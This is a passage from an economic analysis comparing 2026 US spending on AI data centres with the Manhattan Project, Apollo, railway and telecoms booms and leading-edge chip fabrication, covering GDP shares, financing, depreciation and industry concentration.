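The $600 billion comes from *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026), which reported about $150 billion of capex for the five largest cloud companies in the first quarter. Using this figure closes about half the gap. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because the estimates are six months apart, and spending rose by more than half in that time.

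No single factor explains the remaining $60 billion. Both percentages are approximate, and capex includes land, which GDP does not count as investment. But Epoch AI's estimate also includes data centres that other companies built, so even an exact match would have been partly luck. Applying the same two percentages to the third quarter gives $525 billion, or 1.6% of GDP, compared with Klein's figure of 1.2% above average. In both quarters, the corrected company figures are somewhat higher than the national statistics.

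### What a gigawatt costs

Companies usually describe the size of a data centre by the electrical power its computers can draw. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A deal to supply Anthropic, which Epoch AI has analysed, gives an idea of what that much capacity costs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy slightly more than one gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and the systems around them. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion to construct buildings for 1.43 gigawatts at five sites:

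$15.2 billion ÷ 1.43 gigawatts ≈ $10.6 billion per gigawatt

$34.5 billion + $10.6 billion ≈ $45 billion per gigawatt

Construction loans at the individual sites ranged from about $8 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. These figures cover only borrowed money, so the full cost is higher wherever developers also put in their own. A data centre full of Nvidia chips would have a different price. At $45 billion per gigawatt, 1% of US GDP would pay for about seven gigawatts a year.

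Computing equipment accounts for about three-quarters of that cost, and it wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner than the building. Alphabet told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres seven to 40. Replacing the chips in a one-gigawatt site over six years would cost nearly $6 billion a year at current prices. A company that stopped expanding would therefore still need a large capital budget to maintain its existing capacity.

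### Who pays

Until 2026 the largest technology companies paid for most of this spending with cash generated by their businesses. Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their cash capex, and fitted exponential trends to both from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Changing the starting date of the fit moved the crossing to as early as the second quarter or as late as the fourth.

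The five companies spent $556.9 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026). The result was a $14 billion deficit, compared with a $143.5 billion surplus a year earlier. Capex had not exceeded operating cash flow before in records going back to 2011. On a quarterly basis, their combined capex had already exceeded operating cash flow by the second quarter, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

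Epoch AI's trends were less accurate for individual companies. They had Alphabet crossing around the start of 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both spent more than they generated in the third quarter of 2026:

| Company | Operating cash flow minus capex, third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI's projected crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | About mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | First quarter of 2027 |
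| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

The quarterly figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. One bad quarter is not enough to establish a trend, and Alphabet's included a European fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPU systems to sell. By Fitzgerald's count, these four companies together still generated $62 billion more than they spent over the twelve months to September, though that was 70% less than a year before.

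All five companies in Epoch AI's analysis remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over its useful life while the company pays for it upfront. They have covered the shortage of cash partly by returning less to shareholders. Ehsan reports that share buybacks fell by 83% in the first nine months of the year, to $13.6 billion. The five have also borrowed much more, issuing $136 billion of debt in 2025, about a third of their capex, and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised about $12 billion by selling shares and $29 billion by borrowing. Even Microsoft, which still covers its capex from operations, sold $25 billion of bonds in October.

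None of these companies is close to running out of money. Meta holds more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But the pace of building now depends on investors' confidence as well as on sales. Analysts expect the five companies' capex to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027 and their cash flow by only about $340 billion, according to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web (2026). 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects the largest spenders' cash flow to recover only by 2029.

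Hyperscalers are also leasing more. Wachter and Wachter found in Microsoft's filings that its commitments under leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Meta will own only 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them once they are ready.

Outside investors can also finance the equipment directly. In the Anthropic deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks, buys the TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and if they stop, the lenders can claim the machines. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of this debt pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion of the loan has no such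 protection, is repaid last and pays 8.5%. Lenders will evidently take some risk on an AI laboratory alone, but they lent most of the money with an established supplier's backing.

### A range for 2026

AI-related investment inside the United States, as a share of US GDP, is the most suitable main measure for a comparison with national projects. Company capex is becoming a less reliable measure of the build-out because so many parties now pay for it. National statistics include a server installed in Texas whether Meta, a leasing company or a pension fund bought it, and they exclude data centres abroad. Subtracting the normal level of investment from these figures removes most of the computers that businesses would have bought anyway.

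Estimates of the share of the American economy going into AI data centres in 2026 range from 0.8% to 1.6%. The lower end is Epoch AI's estimate for the first quarter, and the upper end is the six companies' third-quarter capital spending, corrected for spending abroad and on other uses. Klein's 1.2% above average is the best single figure for the third quarter. The 3.1% figure covers the six American companies' worldwide spending, so it is useful for judging their financial power but overstates the burden on the American economy.

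## Is AI spending larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo?

The answer depends on what counts as AI spending. In 2026, investment in AI data centres is roughly two to three times as large a share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project or Apollo was in its peak year. One leading laboratory's spending on compute is about a third as large a share as either project was, and the share for the most expensive known training run is close to zero.

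### What the Manhattan Project cost

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 until the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over its plants in January 1947. The official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson published its monthly spending in *The New World* (1962), and the historian Stan Norris copied their table into a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). The yearly totals are:

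| Year | Spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16 million | 0.01% |
| 1943 | $345 million | 0.19% |
| 1944 | $939 million | 0.45% |
| 1945 | $610 million | 0.28% |
| 1946 | $281 million | 0.13% |
| Total | $2,191 million | About 1% of one year's GDP |

The GDP figures behind these shares come from *U.S. Defense Spending*, which lists military budgets in dollars and as percentages of GDP. Military spending of $79.1 billion was 37.8% of GDP in 1944, so GDP was about $209 billion. The list appears to use the government's fiscal years, which then ended in June, but matching project spending to those years changes the shares little. In the twelve months to June 1945, the Manhattan Project spent $857 million, or 0.39% of GDP.

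The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) also puts the peak at 0.4%. It dates that peak to 1946, which must be a mistake, since spending that year was less than a third of the 1944 level. It also cites an early estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944. The actual cost for those years was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much.

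Most of the money went on factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the cost of each site up to the end of 1945:

| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Uranium and other raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
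| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy-water plants | $27 million | 1% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) concludes from these figures that about 80% of the money went on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes, and 4% on the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Fissile material was expensive because less than 1% of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, uranium-235. It is chemically identical to the rest, so the plants had to separate it by a tiny difference in mass. Nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, so the Army built plants for several at once. It also skipped the usual tests of each design in a small pilot plant, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The operators eventually ran three of the methods in sequence. The first plant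 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.86%, the second to 23% and the third to 84%, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*.

By Wellerstein's count, 73% of the Manhattan Project's cost through 1945 was for plant rather than operations. An average cost per bomb is therefore misleading. Brookings divides $20 billion (in 1996 dollars) by the four bombs the project had produced by August 1945, which gives $5 billion each, but the same factories could make many more. Each new bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, whereas an AI model can be copied without another training run.

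### What Apollo cost

NASA told Congress in 1973 that Apollo had cost $25.4 billion, but gave no yearly figures. Totals of $19.4 billion and about $20 billion also circulate. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) recalculates the total from NASA's annual budget submissions, each of which records what the agency had contracted to spend two years earlier. Spacecraft, rockets, development and flight operations cost $20.6 billion. Launch sites, salaries, the tracking network and other indirect costs raised the total to $25.8 billion.

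The Congressional Research Service took its $19.4 billion figure from a table on NASA's history website. Dreier warns against using the table because it omits all indirect costs and mixes budget requests with signed contracts. It also shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The Congressional Research Service's total for Apollo is therefore too low. Its figure for Apollo's peak share of GDP, 0.4%, is still about right, because the two series differ by only about $0.3 billion in 1966.

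Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reproduces the reconstruction year by year:

| Fiscal year | Cost | Fiscal year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $0.06 billion | 1967 | $3.38 billion |
| 1961 | $0.30 billion | 1968 | $3.01 billion |
| 1962 | $0.88 billion | 1969 | $2.45 billion |
| 1963 | $2.00 billion | 1970 | $1.93 billion |
| 1964 | $3.17 billion | 1971 | $1.11 billion |
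| 1965 | $3.20 billion | 1972 | $0.78 billion |
| 1966 | $3.33 billion | 1973 | $0.18 billion |

NASA had committed 84% of the money by June 1969, a month before the first landing. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* dates the peak to 1966. In the dollars of the day, 1967 was slightly higher. Relative to the economy, the peak came earlier still, because GDP grew from about $686 billion in 1964 to $815 billion in 1966:

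1964: $3.17 billion ÷ $686 billion ≈ 0.46%

1966: $3.33 billion ÷ $815 billion ≈ 0.41%

At their peaks, Apollo and the Manhattan Project took almost the same share of GDP. Apollo cost about three times as much overall because it ran for 14 fiscal years. In the spreadsheet *Project Apollo 1960*, Dreier calculates that a programme taking the same share of the economy as Apollo would have cost $655 billion in 2020, or roughly 3% of that year's GDP. In an economy of $32 trillion, it would cost about $1 trillion. Adjusted only for inflation, Apollo cost $309 billion in 2025 dollars.

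### Where 0.9% and 0.7% come from

A widely used list of American mega-projects, by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP and Apollo at 0.7%. Both figures are meant to be the share of GDP in the project's peak spending year, and both are too high.

The Manhattan figure appears to be the cost of the whole project divided by one year's GDP:

Whole project: $2.0 billion ÷ $221 billion (1945) ≈ 0.9%

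Peak year: $0.94 billion ÷ $209 billion (1944) ≈ 0.45%

Tunguz's dollar figure supports this explanation. He puts the project's cost in 1945 at $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Consumer prices have risen about 18-fold since then, so that is about $2 billion in 1945 dollars. The project spent only $610 million that year.

For Apollo, the list gives $59 billion in 2025 dollars for 1966. Prices have risen about tenfold, so the original sum was $5.9 billion. That is the peak of NASA's entire spending, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed*:

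All of NASA: $5.9 billion ÷ $815 billion ≈ 0.7%

Apollo: $3.33 billion ÷ $815 billion ≈ 0.4%

The Planetary Society estimates that Apollo and related programmes took about 60% of NASA's spending in those years. Using NASA's whole budget is reasonable if the subject is the American space effort as a whole, but the figure should then be labelled that way. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* labels its figure this way, giving 0.8% of GDP for NASA at Apollo's peak and 0.4% for the Manhattan Project.

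Both errors make AI look smaller by comparison. If AI investment is 1.2% of GDP, it is about 1.3 times the mistaken figure for the Manhattan Project and 2.7 times the correct one.

### AI on the same measures

The table below has three entries for AI, covering a single training run, a laboratory and the national build-out. The training run is xAI's Grok 4, the most expensive with a published estimate. The laboratory is OpenAI, which spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024 and $17 billion in 2025, and expects to spend $50 billion in 2026. The build-out is AI-related investment in data centres inside the United States. Its yearly share of GDP is the range already given for 2026, and all the 2026 shares assume a GDP of $32 trillion.

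| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | One training run | One laboratory's compute | US data-centre build-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak-year share of US GDP | 0.45% | 0.46% | 0.002% | 0.16% so far | 0.8–1.6% so far |
| Total cost as a share of one year's GDP | 1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.2% | 3–6% |
| Total cost in recent dollars | About $36 billion | $309 billion | $0.5 billion | $74 billion | $1.0–1.8 trillion |
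| Duration | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | Months | 2024–26, continuing | Since 2022, continuing |
| Payer | US government | US government | xAI | OpenAI, from sales and investors | Technology companies and their lenders |
| Workforce | 125,000 at peak | About 400,000 at peak | Hundreds, judging by similar models | Thousands | No agreed count |

Total spending on the build-out is the least certain figure. Goldman Sachs, as reported in AskFuzz's *AI investment set to hit $1 trillion in 2026*, estimates that cumulative AI investment since 2022 could reach about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. This is probably a worldwide total. If it were all in the United States, it would be nearly 6% of a year's US GDP. Goldman puts American AI investment in 2026 at 1.8% of GDP, or about $580 billion of the $1 trillion projected for that year. If the American share was the same in earlier years, cumulative American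 investment is about $1.0 trillion, or 3% of a year's GDP.

The inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project is also imprecise. Wellerstein gives a range of $30–50 billion, depending on the price index. Wages have risen faster than the price of manufactured goods, so an index based on wages gives a higher figure.

A single training run is far smaller than either project on every measure. At the share of GDP it took in 1944, the Manhattan Project would cost about $144 billion a year today, or $390 million a day. Training Grok 4 cost little more than one day of that spending. Even if the most expensive run now costs $1.8 billion, as the trend suggests, that is less than five days of spending.

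Whether a single AI laboratory outspends these projects depends on the measure. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 exceeds the inflation-adjusted cost of the entire Manhattan Project. It also exceeds the cost of Apollo's most expensive year, roughly $42 billion in today's money (Dreier, 2026, *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*). But its share of GDP is only about a third of either project's at its peak, because the economy is now much larger.

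The AI build-out's peak-year spending exceeds that of either project, whichever estimate one uses. Its total cost relative to GDP is well above the Manhattan Project's but may only have matched Apollo's.

Worldwide AI investment since 2013 is only about 20% larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined when the two projects are scaled to today's GDP. Popular comparisons often suggest a wider gap. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, which makes AI about five times as expensive as the two together. But the two projects took about 4% of a year's US GDP between them, equivalent to $1.3 trillion in today's economy. The AI total also includes spending outside the United States.

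No AI figure is exactly comparable to the historical projects. The Manhattan Project's total includes factories, raw materials and weapon design, so the cost of a training run alone is too narrow a comparison. The build-out is too broad, because it includes several companies doing similar research and many servers that answer customers' questions. A laboratory's budget is the best guide to what one organisation needs to compete, and the build-out is the best guide to how much of the economy goes to AI.

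A government could still outspend any one laboratory. Epoch AI calculates that 0.4% of GDP would give a national AI project about $122 billion a year, more than twice OpenAI's compute bill. However, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $130 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026, according to company filings compiled by the Federal Reserve (2026). In 1944 no private company was making a comparable effort to build an atomic bomb.

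Workforces are harder to compare than money. The Manhattan Project employed 125,000 people in June 1944, but turnover was so high that Wellerstein estimates about half a million people worked on it during the war. That was almost 1% of the civilian labour force. WhatItCosts's figure of 400,000 for Apollo includes people involved only indirectly. NASA had nearly 35,000 civil servants by 1964, so most of the 400,000 must have worked for contractors and universities. A comparable count for AI would have to include builders in Texas and chip-factory workers in Taiwan.

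### One customer, one goal and an end date

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one customer, the United States government, and one goal. Anyone could check whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had returned from the Moon. A 2010 paper in *Research Policy*, quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*, argues that the projects were poor models for energy policy, since neither depended on large numbers of people and companies adopting its technology. AI companies, like the energy industry, need millions of customers to choose their products.

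A single customer has great control. In the Manhattan Project, nearly all information on the early decisions reached President Roosevelt through one science adviser, Vannevar Bush. Roosevelt approved the programme, apparently without consulting anyone outside it. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to pay for the work knowing almost nothing about it. Private companies and more than two dozen universities took part, but they worked to the Army's orders. The government also controlled the project's inventions. According to Wellerstein, its patent officers processed 5,600 of them in secret.

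Apollo was a public program, and Congress controlled it through the annual budget. The government stopped requesting money for Apollo when it decided the program had achieved enough. In 1973, NASA wrote in its budget proposal that "FY 1974 funding is not required."

Nobody can end the AI build-out that way. The American government pays for only a small part of it, and a laboratory that stopped would lose its customers to competitors. The companies also have no shared goal that would finish the work once they reached it, since a better model gives them a reason to build a still better one. To direct private AI developers, the government must use laws, contracts or control of their supplies, or take over some of the work itself.

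The Manhattan Project's end date is also partly a matter of bookkeeping. Its accounts close in December 1946 because another agency took over, but the factories kept running. The $2.2 billion covers the first US atomic bombs and the means of making more, but not the far longer effort of building a nuclear arsenal. Comparing it with total AI spending therefore means comparing the start of one programme with an industry that has no agreed end point.

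Cost helped keep the first nuclear programme exclusive. German Army officials judged in early 1942 that a bomb was technically feasible, but decided against a major effort because of the expense, the risk and the time it would take. High cost doesn't always have this effect, as the current AI boom shows. When investors expect a product to earn money, high costs may deter small companies while several large ones still compete to develop it.

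### Railways and telecoms

AI is financed more like past booms in private infrastructure than like the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Competing companies built railways in the nineteenth century and fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s because they expected customers to pay for them.

Tunguz puts American railway investment at 6% of GDP in 1870, citing the economist Melville Ulmer among other sources. That figure is uncertain because GDP statistics for the period are reconstructions and Tunguz's list contains errors elsewhere, but railways probably took a much larger share of the economy than AI does now. Goldman Sachs finds that investment in earlier technologies that were about as widely used typically peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

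By contrast, the research firm TS Lombard predicts that AI will overtake the railway boom as the largest infrastructure project in American history, and it puts AI investment at about 2% of GDP in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). If Tunguz's railway figure is even roughly right, the prediction can hold for dollars spent but not yet for annual share of GDP.

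On the domestic measure, AI investment in 2026 is about the same size as telecoms investment was at its peak in 2000, which was 1.2% of GDP by Slok's figures. Slok concludes that the AI boom is more than twice as large, because forecasters expect hyperscalers to spend 3.1% of GDP on capex in 2027. But that figure includes spending abroad and on things other than AI. AI investment has grown much faster than telecoms investment did. Telecoms investment rose by 0.4 percentage points of GDP in the late 1990s, while by Klein's measure, investment in computing and telecoms equipment and data-centre shells has already risen 1.2 points above its normal level.

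Private booms give governments a different kind of control. Railways and telephone networks were fixed in place, so officials could inspect, regulate and tax them without owning them. But regulation can come late. Congress passed the first major federal law on railway rates, the Interstate Commerce Act, in 1887, 17 years after the railway peak in Tunguz's list. If AI follows the same pattern, several competing companies will own the data centres, and governments will write many of the rules after most of the first wave of building. The comparison fits AI models less well because, unlike railways, they can be copied and taken to another country.

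A boom can also end without a government decision. Wachter and Wachter argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their investment. If investors come to doubt those profits, capital spending could fall quickly. Slok estimates that AI capital spending is rising by about 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year between 2025 and 2027, and warns that it could fall at a similar pace. When telecoms investment fell after 2000, the United States had its mildest post-war recession. Housing investment fell much further between 2006 and 2008, from 6.2% to 3.0% of GDP, and the accompanying recession was severe.

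### What would remain if the spending stopped

When Apollo ended, the United States kept the launch sites and space centres but lost the ability to land people on the Moon. Each mission had used up its rocket, and the government stopped paying for new ones. Dreier expects Artemis, NASA's current lunar programme, to have cost about $105 billion by its first landing, which NASA plans for 2028.

The physical networks of the railway and telecoms booms long outlasted many of the companies that built them. Many American railways went bankrupt after the financial panics of 1873 and 1893, but trains continued to use their tracks. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest builders of fibre networks, filed for bankruptcy in 2002, but their cables kept carrying traffic.

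An AI bust would leave behind less durable assets than a railway bust, since a railway embankment can last for a century. Suppose $75 of every $100 spent on a data centre buys computing equipment with a useful life of six years, and $25 buys a building that lasts 20 years. If each loses value evenly, then six years after spending stops the equipment is worth nothing and the building is worth $17.50. Old chips can run for longer than accountants assume, and power connections may outlast the building, but most of the value would still disappear within a few years.

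The trained models would remain usable, because stored files don't wear out, and running them could remain profitable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and received $16.3 billion in revenue. It has other costs, and customers might leave if its models stopped improving, but a laboratory that could no longer afford to train new models would still have a strong reason to keep selling the old ones.

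A fall in spending would therefore slow the development of new frontier models much more than it would reduce the use of existing ones. It might also spread existing models further, because bankrupt owners sell their equipment cheaply and organisations that could not afford chips during the boom might then be able to buy them. Alternatively, the richest technology companies might buy most of the equipment and increase their share of the world's computing power.

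## How does frontier AI compare with chip fabrication?

Chip manufacturing resembles frontier AI more closely than the Manhattan Project or Apollo does. Private companies build the plants, rely on sales for income and have to keep investing to stay at the leading edge. Frontier AI also depends on this industry, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all advanced AI chips. TSMC and Alphabet spend similar shares of their revenue on capital equipment. The main difference is that anyone with a model's weights can copy them, while every additional chip has to be made in a plant.

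### Why a leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars

A chip plant turns thin discs of silicon, called wafers, into chips. Machines coat a wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, etch the pattern into the material beneath, and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so the machines stand in clean rooms with constantly filtered air.

Lithography scanners, the machines that project the patterns, are the largest part of the equipment bill, according to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*. IET's *The price of independence* puts the price of one scanner at around $200 million. A scanner takes about 30 seconds to expose one layer of one wafer, so a large plant needs many of them.

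The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength short enough to print features smaller than a virus. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is still the only company that makes these scanners, and every leading chipmaker has to queue for them. In July 2026, ASML announced that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028. The next day, an analyst asked TSMC whether rivals might take the extra machines.

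Even with the right machines, a new process at first produces many faulty chips. The share that work is called the yield, and a common approximation is:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

With 0.5 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² phone chip would have a yield of about 61%, but a large AI chip of 8 cm² would yield only 2%. Cutting defects to 0.1 per square centimetre would raise those yields to 90% and 45%. Real yields can be higher, because manufacturers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest. Engineers reduce defects by adjusting hundreds of process steps, which takes years.

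TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The total is five to seven years if a new process also has to be developed, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

A process is also less profitable in its early years. Manufacturers name each generation after a length in nanometres, although Wong and Plummer (2023) warn that the names are mainly marketing and can't be compared directly between companies. TSMC began producing 3-nanometre chips in late 2022 but expected their gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026. By then the 2-nanometre process was reducing margins too (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*, 2026).

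### Rock's law since the 1990s

Rock's law holds that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors* (2025) reports that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the law to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member. *5 Commandments* (Ross, 2003) applies it to manufacturing tools instead of whole plants. The two are easy to confuse. IET gives $12,000 in the late 1960s and $12 million in the late 1990s as the cost of equipping a plant, but *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (Moore, 1995) gives those figures for a single machine.

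A thousandfold increase in about 29 years means the price of a machine doubled every three years, which is faster than Rock's law. The cost of a plant has since risen much more slowly. Moore expected construction of the first $3 billion plant to begin by 1998. In July 2026, TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona, and Wei said this would probably pay for four or more plants, which works out to at most about $25 billion each.

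Rock's law: $3 billion × 2^(28 years ÷ 4) = $384 billion

Doubling every nine years: $3 billion × 2^(28 years ÷ 9) ≈ $26 billion

Rock's law therefore stopped holding sometime after the late 1990s. The comparison is rough, since the plants differ in size and some of the Arizona plants will package chips instead of making them. But even if a plant costs $50 billion, its cost has doubled about every seven years. Consumer prices have also roughly doubled since 1998, so in real terms the cost of a plant has doubled only about every 14 years.

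Moore observed in 1995 that the chip industry's capital costs were rising far faster than its revenue, and that this couldn't continue for long. He predicted that money would come to limit the pace of technical progress.

The cost of frontier AI is now rising much faster than the cost of chip plants. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the cost of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled roughly every year. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $45 billion, nearly as much as two leading-edge chip plants. Moore's argument applies here too, so spending has to slow down unless revenue also keeps doubling every year.

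### From more than 25 manufacturers to three

As plants became more expensive, fewer companies kept building the most advanced ones. The table covers logic chips, which calculate, but not memory chips, which store data.

| Generation | Manufacturers at the leading edge |
|---|---|
| 1990s | More than 25 |
| 14-nanometre class, from 2014 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC |
| 7-nanometre class, from 2018 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
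| 2-nanometre class, from 2025 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

The 1990s figure is a rough count from the newsletter article *Chip Wars*. By 2013, Intel was the only independent company that still both designed and made advanced logic chips, according to The Chip Insider's *From the Front Lines* (2013). Its rival AMD had spun off its plants in 2009 to form GlobalFoundries, which took over IBM's plants in 2015 and abandoned its own 7-nanometre process in 2018. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* lists the same three remaining companies today, all competing to produce 2-nanometre chips, and notes that Japan's Rapidus is trying to join them.

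Companies that stopped investing lost pricing power. In 2019, TSMC was the only 7-nanometre manufacturer that made chips solely for other companies; firms such as Samsung also sold their own. TSMC's revenue per wafer was 13% higher than in 2014, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. Over the same period, revenue per wafer fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at China's SMIC, none of which had moved to processes more advanced than 12 or 14 nanometres. TSMC could use its higher income to pay for the next generation, which its rivals would have had to fund while their prices were falling.

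More companies could design chips even as manufacturing became concentrated. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, describes the split between designers and manufacturers as an efficient response to Rock's law. A contract manufacturer pools orders from many customers, which keeps its machines busy and spreads the cost. Nvidia could therefore become the leading designer of AI chips without owning a plant. AI laboratories that rent their computers have a similar arrangement with cloud companies.

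When GlobalFoundries withdrew, the engineer Paolo Gargini told Communications of the ACM that two leading manufacturers are "sufficient" and three are "great". Two may provide enough competition for technical progress, but a customer shut out by both would have nowhere else to go.

### Capital spending as a share of revenue

TSMC invests about a third of its revenue, slightly less than Alphabet does.

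| Company and period | Capital spending | Revenue | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2025 | $40.9 billion | About $122 billion | 33% |
| TSMC, first quarter of 2026 | $11.1 billion | $35.9 billion | 31% |
| TSMC, second quarter of 2026 | $15.7 billion | $40.2 billion | 39% |
| TSMC, third quarter of 2026 | $13.8 billion | $46.7 billion | 30% |
| TSMC, 2026 guidance | $60–64 billion | About $176 billion | 34–36% |
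| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | About $50 billion | $127.6 billion | 39% |

The 2025 spending comes from TSMC (2026). The third-quarter figures and guidance come from 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026). The 2026 revenue estimate is the sum of revenue for the first three quarters and the midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast, which Nordqvist reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). Alphabet's capital spending is a quarter of its guidance for the year.

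TSMC spends a smaller share of its operating cash flow on capital equipment than the five largest American cloud companies do. It spent 57% in the first half of 2026, while the cloud companies together spent 103% in the first nine months. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expects revenue to keep growing faster than capital spending over the next several years, whereas analysts expect the cloud companies' capital spending to grow faster than their cash flow until at least 2027.

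Alphabet's ratio also understates AI's capital intensity, since much of its revenue comes from search advertising. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts annual revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The six largest American spenders are investing at an annual rate nearly ten times the two companies' combined revenue. Those six also earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services, so the ratio for the whole industry would be lower than ten to one, but still far above TSMC's.

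Amazon alone spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than TSMC plans to spend in the whole year. Several technology companies could therefore afford leading-edge chip plants, but none has one, so the obstacle for companies of this size must be something other than money.

### How long plants and AI chips last

TSMC writes off its manufacturing equipment over about five years, but the equipment keeps working after that. Huang said gross margins on fully depreciated processes are "generally very high". Processes older than 7 nanometres still brought in 21% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In April the company said it would close two plants that use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, sizes that leading-edge plants stopped using more than 20 years ago. TSMC can also convert some machines for newer processes, and it is moving 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production.

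AI chips fall behind sooner. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip was released, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years across chip designs. The chips can still run existing models or train smaller ones after that, so their working life is longer.

The difference comes partly from what each machine produces. Customers design a chip for one manufacturing process, and a carmaker may order the same chip for many years. An AI chip produces calculations, and customers can switch to any newer chip that does them more cheaply. CSET's *AI Chips* said in 2020 that running an AI application on older AI chips or general-purpose chips could cost tens to thousands of times more. An AI company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore replace most of its equipment every few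 years, whereas revenue from an old chip plant can help pay for a new one.

### Copying a model and making another chip

A chip design is also a file that someone could steal. Designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. But engineers prepare the design for one plant's process, using that plant's data. A thief would need that plant's cooperation, or would have to adapt the design to another plant and accept the limits of its process. A stolen model, by contrast, can run on any large enough group of suitable chips, which many organisations own.

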